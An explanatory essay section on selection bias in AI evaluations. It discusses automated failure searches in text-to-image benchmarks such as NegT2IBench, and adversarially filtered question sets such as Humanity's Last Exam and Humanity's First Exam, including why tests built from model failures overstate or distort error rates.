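A style can also be missing from a test because a generator refuses some prompts. *The Adversarial AI-Art* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of over 140,000 images in five categories. From written prompts, Midjourney produced pictures for nearly all of the news photographs but only about 85% of the illustrations from Pixiv, a Japanese art site. Content filters probably account for much of the difference. If the filters mostly blocked pictures of bodies, which are hard to draw, the remaining illustrations would make Midjourney look better than it is, even though nobody had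 selected them.

### How a program searches for failures

People who write test prompts can look only for failures they think of. A program can try many more prompts by repeating three steps:

1. Propose prompts. The program behind LogicVal, for instance, fills 71 templates with different colours, shapes and positions, and checks whether the resulting scene is possible.
2. Score the pictures. *NegT2IBench* (2026), which tests prompts that say what a picture must *not* show, uses one program to find the objects, another to trace their outlines and a third to estimate their depth. If the prompt says that a horse is not behind a computer mouse, the picture passes only if it contains both and the horse is somewhere else.
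3. Group the errors. *NegT2IBench* assigns every failed statement to one of five causes, so that researchers can see patterns instead of a list of bad pictures.

LogicVal and NegT2IBench use fixed sets of prompts. A search such as FailureAtlas uses the errors found so far to choose the next prompts. If pictures with two groups of animals keep failing, the search tries more groups, other animals and different numbers until it finds where the failures begin.

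What counts as a failure depends on how the program scores several pictures from one prompt. *NegT2IBench* reports both the share of pictures that are correct and the share of prompts with at least one correct picture among four. If each picture has an independent 40% chance of being correct, about 87% of prompts will have at least one correct picture. A search that records a prompt only when all four pictures fail will find what the model can hardly do at all and miss what it does unreliably.

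The search also depends on an accurate checker. Suppose 1% of a model's pictures contain a certain mistake, and the checker flags 90% of those but also 5% of the pictures without it. Out of 10,000 pictures, it would flag 90 correctly and 495 wrongly. The search would then concentrate on the kinds of pictures that the checker misjudges. People should therefore look at a sample from each group of errors before reporting that group as a weakness of the model.

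### Selecting against the model

Even a search that works properly can't show how common a failure is, because it looks for prompts on which the model fails. In the covariance formula, a prompt's chance of entering the test rises with its chance of causing a failure, so the test overstates the model's failure rate.

Prompts for equal numbers of two objects failed in 69% of checks. If one in 500 everyday prompts is of this kind, those failures add only about 0.14 percentage points to the model's overall failure rate. To estimate this, researchers need a random sample of such prompts, not just the ones that a search found. A search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate either, because the rule of three assumes random sampling.

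The same bias is common in tests of question answering, where researchers discard questions that are too easy for AI. According to Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the makers of that 2,500-question test removed any question that an AI answered correctly during development. The models used for screening were bound to score close to zero on the remaining questions, however much they knew, so their low scores were weak evidence of how they would do on specialist questions in general. The test is more informative about later models, which were not used to select the questions.

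Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, selected against AI models in a milder way. They wanted questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. They asked five models each candidate question four times and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. A wrong answer also had to seem absurd coming from such a capable system. The finished test has 544 questions in families of four closely related versions.

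Even an easy question can pass this filter, because the models attempt each one twenty times. A question they get wrong 1% of the time has an 18% chance of passing, and one they get wrong 10% of the time has an 88% chance. Harder questions are therefore overrepresented, but the filter also admits many that the models nearly always get right.

This helps explain why the results look so good for a test built from failures. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The newest models may also have improved since the screening in May and June 2026. Some questions probably got in because a model answered wrongly by chance and wouldn't make the same mistake again. The hand-picked images were also affected by this regression to the mean.

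When Kelly and colleagues required models to be right across repeated tries and related versions, the top five averaged only 86%. This could happen without a separate weakness, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time. The stricter score is useful because it shows how small error rates build up when someone relies on a model repeatedly. But both figures come from questions chosen because a model had failed on them, so neither shows the error rate that a typical user would see.

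Choosing test questions that certain models get wrong can also bias a comparison between models. The five screening models came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was a small, fast model that may have made many of the errors. If it did, the test would contain disproportionately many questions on its weak points, and a model from another company with different weak points would have an advantage over it.

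Google DeepMind is offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find tasks that leading models still get wrong, Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. This is a good way to find unknown failures, but entrants have no reason to submit questions the models answered correctly. Unless the organisers also ask how many questions each entrant tried, nobody will know whether a winning question took five attempts to find or five thousand.
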